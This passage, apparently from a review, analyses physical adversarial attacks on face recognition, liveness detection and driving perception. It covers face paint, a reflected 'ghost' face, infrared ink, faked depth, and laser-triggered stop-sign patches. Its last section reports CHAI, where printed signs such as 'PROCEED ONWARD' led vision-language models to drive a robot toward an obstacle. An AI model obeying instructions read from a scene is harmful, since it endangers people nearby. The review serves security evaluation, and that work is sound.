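People can edit their own photographs before posting them, but not the pictures that others take of them in public. Borsukiewicz and colleagues therefore see face paint as a way to resist mass surveillance, for example at a legal protest. Sharif and colleagues mention shoppers who do not want stores to identify them. Blurring faces after capture would require people to trust the camera's operator. Wei and colleagues point out that a physical method can instead prevent the camera from recording an identifiable face.

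The security objection is that the same pattern also works for people the authorities have good reason to look for. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a person on a law-enforcement blacklist who wants to cross a border unrecognised. Dodging can also harm bystanders, because a system that always returns the closest match may name an innocent person. Sharif and colleagues recognised this and suggested evading face detection instead, so that the software finds no face to identify. In digital tests on an older detector, they hid 19 of 20 faces by changing pixels on the face, and all 20 when they also added accessories such as a wig or hat.

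Borsukiewicz and colleagues reply that covering the face is usually a simpler and more effective way for a criminal to hide, and that their paint is meant to make mass surveillance more expensive, not to provide complete anonymity. This is a reasonable answer for bold stripes, which anyone can see, but less convincing for glasses designed to look ordinary, because a guard who would stop someone in a balaclava might not stop someone wearing them. The Luxembourg Army funded the face-paint study, which suggests that the patterns with restricted colours also have military applications.

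Current methods are too unreliable for a protester or a fugitive to depend on. An impersonator may need only one successful frame, but a dodger has to avoid recognition in every frame the system checks. If a pattern works in 70 per cent of frames, roughly the rate for GaP on ArcFace, and the frames are independent, the chance of staying hidden in ten frames is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. Neighbouring frames resemble each other, so the real chance is higher, but the risk of identification is still serious. At a border, an officer can also ask a traveller to remove glasses or wash off paint, a safeguard that a camera watching a crowd lacks.

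## Liveness checks and the security of biometric systems

To unlock a phone or open a gate, an attack usually has to fool the face matcher and get past several other safeguards at once. Most deployed systems run a liveness check, set a strict matching threshold and limit the number of attempts, and some have an attendant who can see the person.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a patch passes the matcher in 30 per cent of attempts and the liveness check in 20 per cent. If the two results are independent, it passes both in 6 per cent of attempts. An attacker who can try five times has about a 27 per cent chance of success (1 − 0.94⁵), and one who can try 50 times has about a 95 per cent chance. In practice the results are unlikely to be independent, because a stronger pattern may change the similarity score more but also look less like skin.

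Limiting attempts also makes an attack harder to design. The search for the GaP forehead patch needed about 10,000 similarity scores, but a locked phone only accepts or rejects a face and requires a passcode after a few failures. The attacker therefore has to design the pattern on another model and rely on it to fool the phone as well.

### The error rates in ISO/IEC 30107-3

The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 describes how to test presentation attack detection. In a presentation attack, someone shows the sensor an object or a human characteristic in order to interfere with the system's policy. The definition covers photographs, masks and adversarial glasses, but not a fake image file that an attacker inserts behind the camera. Three error rates are relevant here:

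- APCER (attack presentation classification error rate) is the share of attacks that the liveness check wrongly accepts as genuine.
- BPCER (bona fide presentation classification error rate) is the share of genuine presentations that it wrongly rejects as attacks.
- IAPAR (impostor attack presentation accept rate) is the share of impersonation attacks that the complete system accepts.

A liveness check computes a score and compares it with a threshold, so an operator can lower the share of attacks accepted (APCER) only by rejecting a larger share of genuine users (BPCER), and vice versa. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, therefore fix one rate at 1 per cent and report the other. They suggest limiting BPCER where attacks are rare and delays are disruptive, as at automated border gates, and limiting APCER where fraud is expensive, as in access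 to bank accounts.

### What NIST found in 82 algorithms

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Ngan and colleagues work, tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers in early 2023. The test set had about 20,000 attack presentations and 21,000 genuine ones. The table gives the lowest share of attacks that any algorithm missed when it wrongly rejected 1 per cent of genuine images. NIST tested separate functions for detecting impersonation and evasion, its term for dodging.

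| Attack | Missed by the best impersonation detector | Missed by the best evasion detector |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Photograph or screen, edges visible | 0% | 0.9% |
| Photograph or screen, edges out of view | 0.5% | 6% |
| Protective face mask | not tested | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 13% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 62% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 14% |

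The results in each column come from different algorithms, so no single product performed as well as the column suggests. A detector could also score zero by chance. NIST had only 207 images of silicone masks, and if they were independent, a detector that misses 1.4 per cent of such masks would have about a 5 per cent chance of catching them all.

Both columns for attack type 4 refer to the same 619 images, yet the best evasion detector missed almost five times as many as the best impersonation detector. Part of the gap may arise because fewer algorithms, only 27, offered evasion detection. At a stricter setting that missed only 1 per cent of type 4 impersonation attacks, detectors rejected at least 20 per cent of genuine images.

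The algorithms were less accurate at detecting a photograph or screen when its edges and the attacker's hands were out of view. This suggests that some algorithms relied on the surroundings instead of the face. Many algorithms did better on video than on a single image. Adding the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms gave more accurate results than the best single algorithm for every type of impersonation attack.

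These results provide little evidence about optical perturbations. NIST described only the attack types that several developers could detect well, and none was an adversarial pattern. The test covered software that examines a finished colour image, so it excluded infrared and depth sensors, requests to move the head, and fake images that bypass the camera. *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (2022) does report that patches designed in a three-dimensional simulation passed a commercial liveness service more consistently.

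### A second face reflected in glass

*Ghost Attack* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, 2026) adapts Pepper's ghost, a nineteenth-century stage illusion in which a sheet of glass reflects a hidden figure so that it seems to stand among the actors. The researchers placed an angled pane of glass between the camera and a face, so that the camera recorded that face overlaid with the reflection of another person's face from a screen. EvilEye combines two images in much the same way, but Ghost Attack shows an ordinary portrait instead of an optimised pattern, so the attacker needs no access to the matcher.

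If the glass reflects a fraction R of the light, the camera receives

I_captured = (1 − R) · I_face + R · I_ghost

where I_face and I_ghost are the brightness of the real face and the screen, measured in nits (candelas per square metre). Fitzsimmons and Czajka estimate R at about 9 per cent. With a 1,000-nit ghost and a 100-nit face, the camera receives 0.09 × 1,000 = 90 from the ghost and 0.91 × 100 = 91 from the face, so the two are about equally bright. This tenfold ratio was the strongest setting in their test. If both sources are equally bright, the ghost contributes only 9 per cent of the light.

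Their equations give a lower reflectance. For light polarised in the two possible directions, a glass surface reflects

R_s = [(n₁ cos θ_i − n₂ cos θ_t) / (n₁ cos θ_i + n₂ cos θ_t)]²

R_p = [(n₁ cos θ_t − n₂ cos θ_i) / (n₁ cos θ_t + n₂ cos θ_i)]²

where n₁ = 1 for air, n₂ = 1.5 for glass, and θ_i and θ_t are the angles of the light outside and inside the glass. At 45 degrees, R_s is 9.2 per cent and R_p is 0.8 per cent, which average 5.0 per cent. But these equations describe one surface, and a pane has two. Including the reflection from the back surface and the light that bounces around inside the glass raises the average to 9.3 per cent. The estimate of 9 per cent is therefore reasonable for a pane, even though the published equations do not produce it. With a reflectance of 5 per cent, the ghost in the example would be only about half as bright as the face.

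The same formula shows why the attack suits indoor use. The brightness of a matt surface is its reflectance times the light falling on it, divided by π. Skin that reflects 40 per cent of the light, a figure chosen for illustration, has a brightness of about 64 nits in a 500-lux office. The ghost from the 1,000-nit source would then be brighter than the face, at 90 nits to 58. In daylight of 10,000 lux, the face would reach about 1,270 nits and the ghost would be only 8 per cent as bright.

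### Who the matchers thought they saw

Fitzsimmons and Czajka recorded 100 videos, each with a different person's face behind the glass, and ran five open-source matchers on 8,482 frames. In the table, "any wrong person" includes people who were neither behind the glass nor on the reflected screen.

| Matcher | Any wrong person, 5% false match rate | Projected person, 5% false match rate | Any wrong person, 1% false match rate | Projected person, 1% false match rate |
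|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 32.75% | 6.73% | 13.67% | 0% |
| VGG-Face | 26.70% | 6.07% | 2.84% | 2.84% |
| buffalo_l | 9.30% | 9.30% | 7.26% | 7.26% |
| AdaFace | 8.35% | 8.35% | 5.52% | 5.52% |
| MagFace | 0.55% | 0.47% | 0.04% | 0% |

The highest figure, 32.75 per cent for ArcFace, mostly reflects matches with a third person. The matcher accepted 25.34 per cent of frames as someone whose face was not in the picture. Such errors are unsurprising at so loose a threshold. If each comparison has an independent 5 per cent chance of a false match, an unrelated face compared with 98 other people has an over 99 per cent chance of matching at least one of them. A blended image that no longer resembles its owner can therefore easily match someone else, but this does not help an attacker who wants to unlock a particular person's phone.

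The evidence of impersonation is better for buffalo_l and AdaFace, which had no third-person matches. At the 1 per cent threshold, buffalo_l accepted at least one frame as the projected person in 27 of the 100 videos and AdaFace did so in 22, whereas chance would produce a match for roughly one pair of people in 100. The per-frame rates may understate how well the strongest form of the attack works, because each video also included weaker settings.

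However, both thresholds are lenient. The projector test on a commercial matcher in 2020 used a false match rate of 0.01 per cent, a hundred times stricter than the lower of these two. Fitzsimmons and Czajka did not test a threshold that strict, and they expect an attacker would need a brighter ghost and different equipment to pass it.

### Why the liveness result is weak

The faces behind the glass were photographs on a laptop, which Fitzsimmons and Czajka used instead of live people because such a test is easier to repeat. This is a reasonable shortcut for testing a matcher, but a face on a laptop is itself a presentation attack that a liveness check should reject. The table gives the share of frames that each liveness model accepted as live.

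| Liveness model | Laptop face, no ghost | Laptop face, strongest ghost |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 94.25% | 94.50% |
| DeepPixBiS | 89.75% | 79.50% |
| DeepFace | 95.00% | 89.25% |

All three models failed to detect the laptop even without the ghost. Adding the ghost made two of them less likely to accept the face as live and had almost no effect on the third. The high acceptance rates therefore don't show that a ghost can pass a working liveness check. The best algorithms in NIST's test missed hardly any photographs or screens. To test whether a ghost can pass such a check, researchers would have to film real people with and without the ghost and use a liveness check that rejects faces shown on a laptop.

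Fitzsimmons and Czajka also claim that the attack evades the matcher, the liveness check and morph detection at once. A morph is a blend of two people's portraits that both people can use, for example in a passport. The morph detectors missed between 16 and 61 per cent of the ghost frames when set to wrongly flag 3 per cent of genuine faces. But the tables give a separate error rate for each check, not the share of frames that passed all three. The ghost images made poor morphs, since at most 0.39 per cent of frames matched both people.

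The same researchers used faces shown on a laptop screen in *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, 2026), which studied radio interference with a phone camera. They say that recapturing faces from a screen does not matter in that study because they are not testing liveness detection, but this reason does not apply to Ghost Attack. The interference left faint vertical lines in the image and raised matchers' rejection rate for genuine users to as much as 100 per cent. Because the interference acts on the camera's electronics, it falls outside the standard's definition of a presentation attack.

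### Ink that only an infrared camera sees

Some systems light the face with a near-infrared lamp and record only the infrared reflection. Coloured make-up and projected visible light then have little effect. A phone or tablet screen emits very little infrared, so a face displayed on one looks dark to the camera.

In response, an attacker can change how the skin reflects infrared. Xie, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models*, painted patches on the face with an ink that absorbs infrared but is nearly transparent in visible light, so the patches look dark to the infrared camera and are hardly visible to people nearby.

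The attack optimises the shape and position of four patches, keeping them off the eyes and mouth. It is black-box and uses only the names and probabilities that the matcher returns. The search starts with a group of random designs, combines and alters them, and keeps those that most reduce the probability returned for the wearer's own name.

The brightness of a patch depends on the angles of the lamp and the camera, so simulating the ink as pure black was not accurate enough. Xie and colleagues therefore added a model of how skin reflects infrared. In physical tests on the matcher LightCNN, this raised the success rate from 18.5 to 83.5 per cent.

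They filmed each attack for 35 seconds while the wearer turned their head. They compared the ink with printed glasses from an earlier attack and with randomly applied ink. The table shows the share of frames in which the matcher ranked someone else first.

| Matcher | Optimised ink | Printed glasses | Random ink |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeSt | 95.42% | 100% | 90.91% |
| LightCNN | 83.49% | 55.44% | 28.86% |
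| LightCNN-DVG | 80.05% | 22.54% | 13.89% |
| LightCNN-Rob | 70.82% | 78.74% | 50.28% |

The optimised ink succeeded in 82 per cent of frames on average, but random ink succeeded in 46 per cent. Almost any dark patches worked on ResNeSt, but optimisation made a large difference on LightCNN and LightCNN-DVG.

All these figures are for dodging in a system that always returns the most similar person, whereas a phone would also require the similarity to pass a threshold. In digital tests, Xie and colleagues made the matchers choose a particular wrong person in about 52 per cent of cases on average. For physical impersonation, they report only how far the probability assigned to the wearer's true identity fell. They did not test any liveness check, and their ink may behave differently with cameras that use another infrared wavelength.

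### Falsifying the shape of a face

A depth sensor can tell a face from a flat photograph. In one common structured-light method, which measures shape from the bending of projected stripes, the projector shows N striped images, each shifted by an equal step. The brightness of a point in image n is

I_n = A + B · cos(φ − 2πn/N)

where A is the average brightness, B is the contrast of the stripes, and φ is the phase, the point's position within a stripe. Software recovers the phase from

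φ = arctan[ Σ I_n sin(2πn/N) / Σ I_n cos(2πn/N) ]

It then works out which stripe lit the point and calculates the distance by triangulation.

The formula gives some protection against added light. A steady lamp or a fixed pattern from a second projector adds the same amount c to all N measurements of a point. With three or more equally spaced steps, the sines and cosines each sum to zero, so c cancels and the phase stays the same, provided the camera does not saturate.

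Li et al. avoided this protection in two ways. Their first attack slightly shifts the stripes that the system projects, so the attacker has to control the system's projector. The second attack uses an extra projector and targets systems in which a neural network estimates the phase from a single image, so there are no other measurements to cancel the added light.

In tests on ten people, both attacks made the recogniser give a wrong name in 90 per cent of cases and a wrong name chosen by the attacker in 40 per cent. These rates are rough estimates because so few people were tested. Li and colleagues used their own projectors and an industrial camera, and had full access to a recogniser that chose from a fixed list of names. They did not test the attacks on phones or infrared scanners, though they write that the approach could extend to the scanners.

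In *DepthFake*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) attacked the depth sensor's liveness function more directly. They projected a designed light pattern onto a flat photograph of the victim, which made the sensor calculate the depth of a real face. The photograph also carried an adversarial pattern for the colour camera.

| Extra sensor | What it should expose | How researchers have misled it |
|---|---|---|
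| Near-infrared camera and lamp | Faces on screens, coloured make-up, projected visible light | Infrared-absorbing ink, printed glasses |
| Structured-light depth sensor | Flat photographs and screens | Altered or added stripes, false depth on a photograph |

In a Ghost Attack on a real person, infrared light from a depth sensor would probably pass mostly through the pane. The sensor would then measure a real three-dimensional face, so a flatness check might miss the attack. A near-infrared matcher would probably capture mainly the attacker's own face, because the screen adds little infrared, and should reject the match. Fitzsimmons and Czajka did not test either type of hardware.

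### Unlocking a phone

A thief with someone else's phone has to impersonate its owner, so dodging recognition or matching a different person is useless. The phone limits the number of attempts, and the manufacturer can design the camera, lamps and software to work together. Ngan and colleagues list depth sensors, infrared lamps and flashing lights among the possible checks on such a device.

The infrared and structured-light experiments therefore don't show that an attacker could unlock a current phone that combines both kinds of sensor. The ink experiments give no success rate for physical impersonation, and Li and colleagues used their own equipment. Phones that unlock with only an ordinary front camera are more exposed, because they have to rely on software like the kind NIST tested.

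### Border gates with an attendant

An automated gate compares the traveller with the photograph in the passport. A person using someone else's passport has to impersonate its holder, because a failed match sends the traveller to an officer. Setting up a projector or a pane of glass in view of an attendant would be difficult. Transparent ink is easier to hide, but its physical tests showed only that it can prevent recognition, not that it can make one person match another's photograph.

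Attendants can't inspect every traveller closely, and Ngan and colleagues note that some countries' border systems may have no liveness hardware at the gate and rely on software on a server. Suppose 10,000 people pass through such gates in a day, one of them is an attacker, and the software wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine travellers (its BPCER) and misses 13 per cent of attacks (its APCER). It would raise about 100 false alarms and have an 87 per cent chance of detecting the attacker. With so many false alarms, staff may not look carefully when an alarm is real.

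A traveller might also want to match their own passport but not a watchlist. The pattern then has to keep the similarity score for the passport photograph above its threshold while pushing the score for the watchlist photograph below its own, which is difficult if the two photographs look alike.

### Remote identity checks

Of the four uses discussed here, opening a bank account from home is the one where Ghost Attack would be most practical. The attacker chooses the room, the lighting and often the camera, and no attendant is present to notice a pane of glass. The attacker can also rehearse on other software first. Keeping the edges of a screen out of view is possible too, and in NIST's test this made photographs and screens harder to detect.

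An attacker at home may not need optics, though. Ngan and colleagues warn that software can have difficulty distinguishing a real camera from a virtual one, which sends a prepared video instead of a live picture. This attack avoids the losses from printing, projection and blur. A better optical liveness check will not stop it if the forged video looks like a genuine recording.

The service can ask the user to blink or turn their head. Fitzsimmons and Czajka suggest that an attacker could respond to such requests with a moving ghost, but they tested only still portraits. The service can also limit repeated applications and send doubtful cases to a human reviewer, who would need to see more than the single frame the matcher accepted.

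### Watchlist surveillance

When a camera searches a crowd for wanted people, the attacker instead wants to avoid a match and can walk past without cooperating with any liveness check. Infrared lamps and structured light are also harder to use at a distance and on several moving people at once.

The operator must set a very strict threshold because the list is so large. If the system compares each passer-by with 10,000 people at a false match rate of 0.01 per cent, an innocent person has about a 63 per cent chance of matching at least one entry, assuming independent comparisons. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent requires a false match rate of 0.0001 per cent, and the stricter threshold this requires also makes dodging easier.

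Liveness software could flag faces that look altered, but in NIST's tests it was worse at detecting evasion than impersonation for most attacks tested in both ways. An alarm also does not establish intent. The best algorithms detected every protective face mask in the test, but most people who wear such masks are not hiding from a watchlist, so someone still has to decide whether to stop a person who is flagged.

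## From a misread frame to a driving error

An impersonator may need only one accepted frame to unlock a phone, but a car's software usually combines many frames before it acts. The detector sends its output to a tracker, which links detections of the same object across frames. Some systems also store the signs they have found or compare them with a map. A planner then chooses a path and a speed, and a controller steers and brakes. An optical perturbation directly affects only the detector, and any later stage can cancel the error.

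### Counting frames

Suppose the software accepts a sign only if it gets the same reading in at least 7 of 10 frames. If an attack produces the false reading in each frame with probability p, and the frames are independent, the chance that the software accepts it is

Σ_{k=7}^{10} C(10, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^{10−k}

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 10. A per-frame success rate of 80 per cent gives 88 per cent, and one of 50 per cent gives 17 per cent. The rule therefore blocks most weak attacks but slightly helps a strong one.

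Successive frames are not independent, however. A car at 50 km/h moves less than half a metre between frames if the camera takes 30 a second, so ten frames show the sign at similar distances and angles and in the same light. A pattern that fails in one frame will probably fail in the next. If all ten frames always agreed, the chances would be 80 and 50 per cent.

Differences between approaches have a similar effect. Suppose the attack works in 90 per cent of frames on half of all approaches and in 10 per cent on the other half, perhaps because the light differs. The average is still 50 per cent, but the software accepts the false reading on about 49 per cent of approaches instead of 17 per cent.

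### Tracking and braking distance

Trackers typically use runs of consecutive frames to decide when to start or stop following an object. With settings from Baidu Apollo, an industrial driving system, the tracker starts following an object after four detections in a row and drops it after six misses in a row. One research tracker drops an object after 40 misses. If an attack hides a sign in 90 per cent of frames, and each frame is independent of the others, the detector has a 53 per cent chance of missing the sign in all of six given consecutive frames and a 1.5 per cent chance of missing it in all of 40.

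The timing of the misses also matters. A car travelling at speed v and braking at deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/(2a). At 35 mph (56 km/h), this is about 20 metres with hard braking at 6 m/s² and 36 metres with gentler braking at 3.4 m/s². To make the car run a stop sign, an attack has to keep the sign out of the tracker until the car is closer than its braking distance and can't stop in time even if it detects the sign.

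### Stop signs in a simulated drive

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested whether published stop-sign attacks would make a complete driving system run the sign. The researchers filmed printed signs outdoors from 45 to 4 metres away and measured how often each detector missed the sign in each distance range. A simulator then randomly deleted detections at those rates and passed the rest to a tracker, Apollo's planner and a standard controller. The simulated car drove at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed.

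None of the original attacks made the car cross the stop line. The researchers then used full access to the detectors to redesign the patterns for three combinations of attack and detector. The table compares the original and redesigned patterns, leaving out speeds at which the car also overran unaltered signs.

| Detector | Original: average miss rate | Original: runs over the line | Redesigned: average miss rate | Redesigned: runs over the line |
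|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 0% | 87.8% | 100% at 25 mph |
| YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 0% | 70.4% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 0% | 62.3% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

The average miss rate is a poor guide to what the car does. The redesigned pattern for YOLO v5 had a lower miss rate than the original pattern for YOLO v2, yet it made the car cross the line in every run at 35 mph, while the original never did.

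The 71.2 per cent for YOLO v2 is also misleading. It averages nine distance ranges, and in the five beyond 20 metres the detector never found the unaltered sign either. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the patterned sign slightly more often than the plain one. The pattern reduced detection only within 10 metres, from 100 to 90 per cent at 5 to 10 metres and to 58 per cent in the last metre of the test. The zero violations for this detector are therefore weak evidence of how much protection tracking provides, because the attack had hardly any effect on detection.

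In the redesign, Wang and colleagues weighted sign sizes by how often each appears as a car approaches, whereas earlier attackers had weighted all sizes equally during expectation over transformation. A sign's width in the image, s, is inversely proportional to its distance, so at a constant driving speed the number of frames in which the sign has a given width is proportional to 1/s². A width of 20 pixels is 25 times as common as one of 100 pixels. They also restricted the search to distances between the car's minimum braking distance and the farthest point at which the detector can find the sign.

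The finding that earlier attacks had no effect depends on hard braking. When the researchers limited braking to 3.4 m/s², the original YOLO v5 pattern made the car cross the line at 35 mph in 20 per cent of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50 per cent with those of Autoware.AI, another driving system. They give no matching rate for unaltered signs. The finding also doesn't extend to pedestrians. A shirt from earlier research, patterned to hide its wearer from detectors, led to collisions in an average of 47 per cent of simulated runs.

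The simulator also deleted detections independently within each distance range. Real misses tend to cluster, so they are more likely to form a run long enough to end a track. The simulation may therefore understate the danger from a moderately successful attack.

### Four production cars on a rooftop

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, using altered speed limit signs in real driving. Later tests also used one car model at a time. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four of these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, 2023 Toyota Camry, 2023 Nissan Sentra, 2023 Mazda CX-30 and 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They did not disclose which four they tested or which result belongs to which car.

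The researchers used three published methods for hiding signs with printed patches, including the sticker method from Eykholt's group. They designed each patch on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on the patches also working against the cars' software, which was unknown to them. They then drove each car past the signs on an empty rooftop car park, in sunshine of 25,000 to 30,000 lux and at 5 mph, the site's limit. They counted an attack as successful if the car's display did not show the sign when the driver needed it. They ran every combination three times.

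| Car and sign | Combinations that hid the sign | Car kept a vanished sign in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| Car 2, stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 2, 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 3, 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 4, 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Two of the 30 combinations worked in all three runs, and the other 28 failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.7 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent when the original researchers tested transfer between academic models.

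Those earlier rates also did not predict which attack would work. The sticker method had the lowest reported transfer rate, 18.9 per cent, but produced one of the two successes. The method with the highest rate, 89.8 per cent, failed on all four cars, although its inventors had reported success on an unnamed commercial vehicle.

Wang and colleagues are too confident when they argue that more runs would probably not have changed the individual results because all three runs of each combination agreed. An attack that worked on 63 per cent of passes would still fail three times in a row about 5 per cent of the time. The pattern across all 30 combinations is much better evidence than the result for any single combination.

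The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This figure counts all sales of five brands, but they tested only four of the brands, and one model from each. If the untested brand was Toyota, the largest, the share falls to about 19 per cent. Both figures assume that all of a brand's models use the same system.

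Map data can't explain the failures, because the signs were on the rooftop only temporarily and weren't on any map. On a public road, a map might show a stop sign that the camera missed. But for 12 of the 13 brands known to offer sign recognition, including those tested, the researchers found no evidence that the system uses anything except the camera.

### How sign memory changes the result

To test whether the cars stored signs, the researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary tracking typically drops a lost object within three seconds, but these cars stored the sign's type and position until they had passed that position.

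Memory makes hiding a sign harder, because the car needs to detect it only once. Divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign. If f_j is the attack's success rate in stretch j, and the stretches are independent, the chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach is

f_1 · f_2 · … · f_m

Memory has the opposite effect on an attack that creates a false sign, which has to succeed in only one stretch. Its chance is

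1 − (1 − f_1)(1 − f_2) … (1 − f_m)

With five stretches and a 50 per cent success rate in each, an attacker hides a real sign on 3 per cent of approaches but creates a false one on 97 per cent.

Wang and colleagues applied these formulas to printed patterns that they had filmed outdoors. With full access to the detector, the three hiding attacks succeeded in an average of 47.5 to 87.1 per cent of frames, but memory would reduce this to between 5.2 and 45.1 per cent of approaches. For patterns transferred to six other detectors, memory would reduce the average from 39.1 per cent of frames to 12.6 per cent of approaches. Memory favours attacks that create false signs over those that hide real ones. One of the methods can do both, and under transfer its false stop signs would appear on 64.2 per cent of approaches, while its hiding attack would work on 12.4 per cent. The false-sign posters that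 Ma and colleagues demonstrated on two production cars in 2025 had the same advantage if those cars also stored signs.

The formulas probably exaggerate the difference, because stretches of the same approach share the same light, camera and detector. If an attack either works throughout an approach or fails throughout, memory makes no difference.

Differences between the cars' detectors must also have affected the rooftop results, because memory alone can't explain them. Car 1 did not store signs, yet all six attacks on it failed. Car 2 did store them, and it was the only car that any attack fooled.

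Driving at 5 mph probably helped the cars that store signs. If a car can detect a sign from 30 metres away and needs one second to store it, the approach contains about 13 one-second stretches at 5 mph and 2 at 35 mph. An attack that works in 90 per cent of stretches would then hide the sign on 24 per cent of approaches at the lower speed and 82 per cent at the higher one. The low success rate on the rooftop may not apply at normal road speeds.

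If an attack makes a car misread one sign as another, the result depends on whether a later reading replaces the stored one, which the researchers did not test. The spinning infrared display of Kühr and colleagues often misled a classifier at 10 to 20 metres but not at 5. A car that updates its stored reading would recover the correct speed limit just before passing such a sign, while one that keeps the first reading would not.

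### A patch that a laser switches on

A printed patch affects every susceptible car that passes, so someone may notice the errors and remove it. An earlier attack, TPatch, avoided this with a patch that works only while sound waves disturb the camera's image stabiliser. However, the attacker had to be within about 7 metres of the car. *L-HAWK* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the sound with a pulsed laser. A camera with a rolling shutter records the pulses as a coloured stripe, and the detector makes the intended error only when the stripe overlaps the patch.

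The attacker must design the patch and stripe together. The optimisation favours patches that cause the error with the stripe but leave the detector's output correct without it. It alternates between improving the patch and choosing a better stripe. Light scattered inside the lens makes the real stripe uneven. The researchers measured this unevenness by comparing frames taken before and after they switched on the laser, then included it in the simulation. In digital tests, the full method averaged a 94.4 per cent success rate, compared with 41.8 per cent without the measured stripes.

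In the main driving test, a car with a dashboard camera approached the patch at 5 km/h. The paper reports an average success rate of 91.9 per cent for hiding stop signs and creating false objects "at an attack distance of 50 m". That distance is from the laser to the car. The camera was only 15 metres from the patch at the start and 1 metre from it at the end.

The 91.9 per cent is also an average over the best 50 consecutive frames from videos of about 300. This measure can hide long periods of failure. For one patch meant to change an object's class on YOLO v5, the rate was 100 per cent for the best 50 frames, 50 per cent for the best 100 and 33.3 per cent for the best 150, so the patch worked in only 50 of those 150 frames.

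A separate test used all valid frames between 15 metres and 1 metre, which gives a better idea of a real approach.

| Car's speed | Valid frames | Stop sign hidden | False object created | Object's class changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 150 | 100% | 85.3% | 69.3% |
| 30 km/h | 50 | 92% | 66% | 52% |
| 50 km/h | 25 | 84% | 52% | 32% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to the difficulty of keeping the laser on the camera of a faster car. Hiding worked best, partly because the green stripe removes the red that a detector uses to recognise a stop sign. The patch may therefore contribute less to those rates than it appears to. The brightest test was at 2,237 lux, far below full daylight.

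A car could still obey the sign despite the high hiding rates. Hard braking from 50 km/h takes about 16 metres, so if the detector finds the sign beyond 15 metres, the car could already have stored it or started to brake. The attack's short range matters less for a false sign, because one brief detection may be enough.

L-HAWK's main advance is that the attacker can leave a harmless-looking patch in place and choose which car to target and when. *The Fluorescent Veil* describes similar control, using ultraviolet light to switch on fluorescent ink, and reports a success rate of 98.31 per cent in low light. Liu and colleagues also attacked a small robot that stops at stop signs, and it responded wrongly in more than 80 per cent of tests on average. They did not attack a production car's driving software.

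### Models that plan directly from images

Some newer driving systems are end-to-end models, in which one network turns camera images into a planned path. These models may have no separate sign detector or tracker to correct an error, so researchers evaluate the path itself.

*Off the Rails* (2026) tested printed-style patches on such planners with NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths on recorded driving scenes. For the planner DiffusionDrive, the share of plans that came within a dangerously short time of a collision rose from 4.9 to 22.8 per cent. In one recorded drive, the planner already had trouble without any attack, with a collision rate of 16.7 per cent. The rate doubled to 33.3 per cent under attack, but the planner never left the road or drove the wrong way.

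In a closed-loop test, the simulated car carries out each plan and the camera view changes accordingly, so the test, unlike a recorded scene, can show how one bad plan affects the next camera image. *AD²* (2026) ran such tests on a 1,130-metre route with dense traffic, varied the interval between attacks, and counted collisions and the red lights and stop signs that the car ran. Its attacks included small changes made directly to the pixels, which can show how sensitive a model is, but not how easily someone could disturb it from the roadside.

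*Beyond Crash* (2026) had the more ambitious goal of steering a car along a route of the attacker's choice, which requires control over many successive decisions instead of a single error. The researchers tested their patches in closed-loop simulation and on a small model car at two indoor sites, not on a full-size vehicle.

### Signs that a model reads and obeys

Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, can read a sign and treat its words as an instruction. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) exploited this with signs that anyone can read, such as "PROCEED ONWARD". The model reads the sign correctly and errs by obeying it, whereas an optical perturbation makes a model misperceive what is there.

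In this black-box attack, a language model suggests short commands, and a search tries combinations of wording and colours on a set of images. In tests with DriveLM, a research system that makes driving decisions by answering questions about camera images, GPT-4o gave the attacker's chosen action for 81.8 per cent of images. On images that the search had not used, the rate was 81.9 per cent, compared with 2.1 per cent without a sign. These rates are for still images with the sign added digitally, not for actual drives.

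The meaning of the words matters, because signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked. The appearance of the sign matters too. In one example, a "Proceed" sign failed in one set of colours and worked in another. In a drone-landing task, choosing the colours as well as the words raised GPT-4o's error rate from 25.5 to 72.8 per cent.

Burbano and colleagues also printed signs and photographed them with a small robot car's camera while another robot blocked the car's path. GPT-4o directed the car to proceed in 87.8 per cent of cases with the sign on the obstacle, 92.5 per cent with the sign beside the obstacle, and 4.3 per cent without a sign. In one answer, it identified the risk of a collision but treated the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. For InternVL, a smaller open model, the rates were 54.3 per cent with the sign on the obstacle, 42.1 per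 cent with the sign beside it, and 17.4 per cent without a sign.

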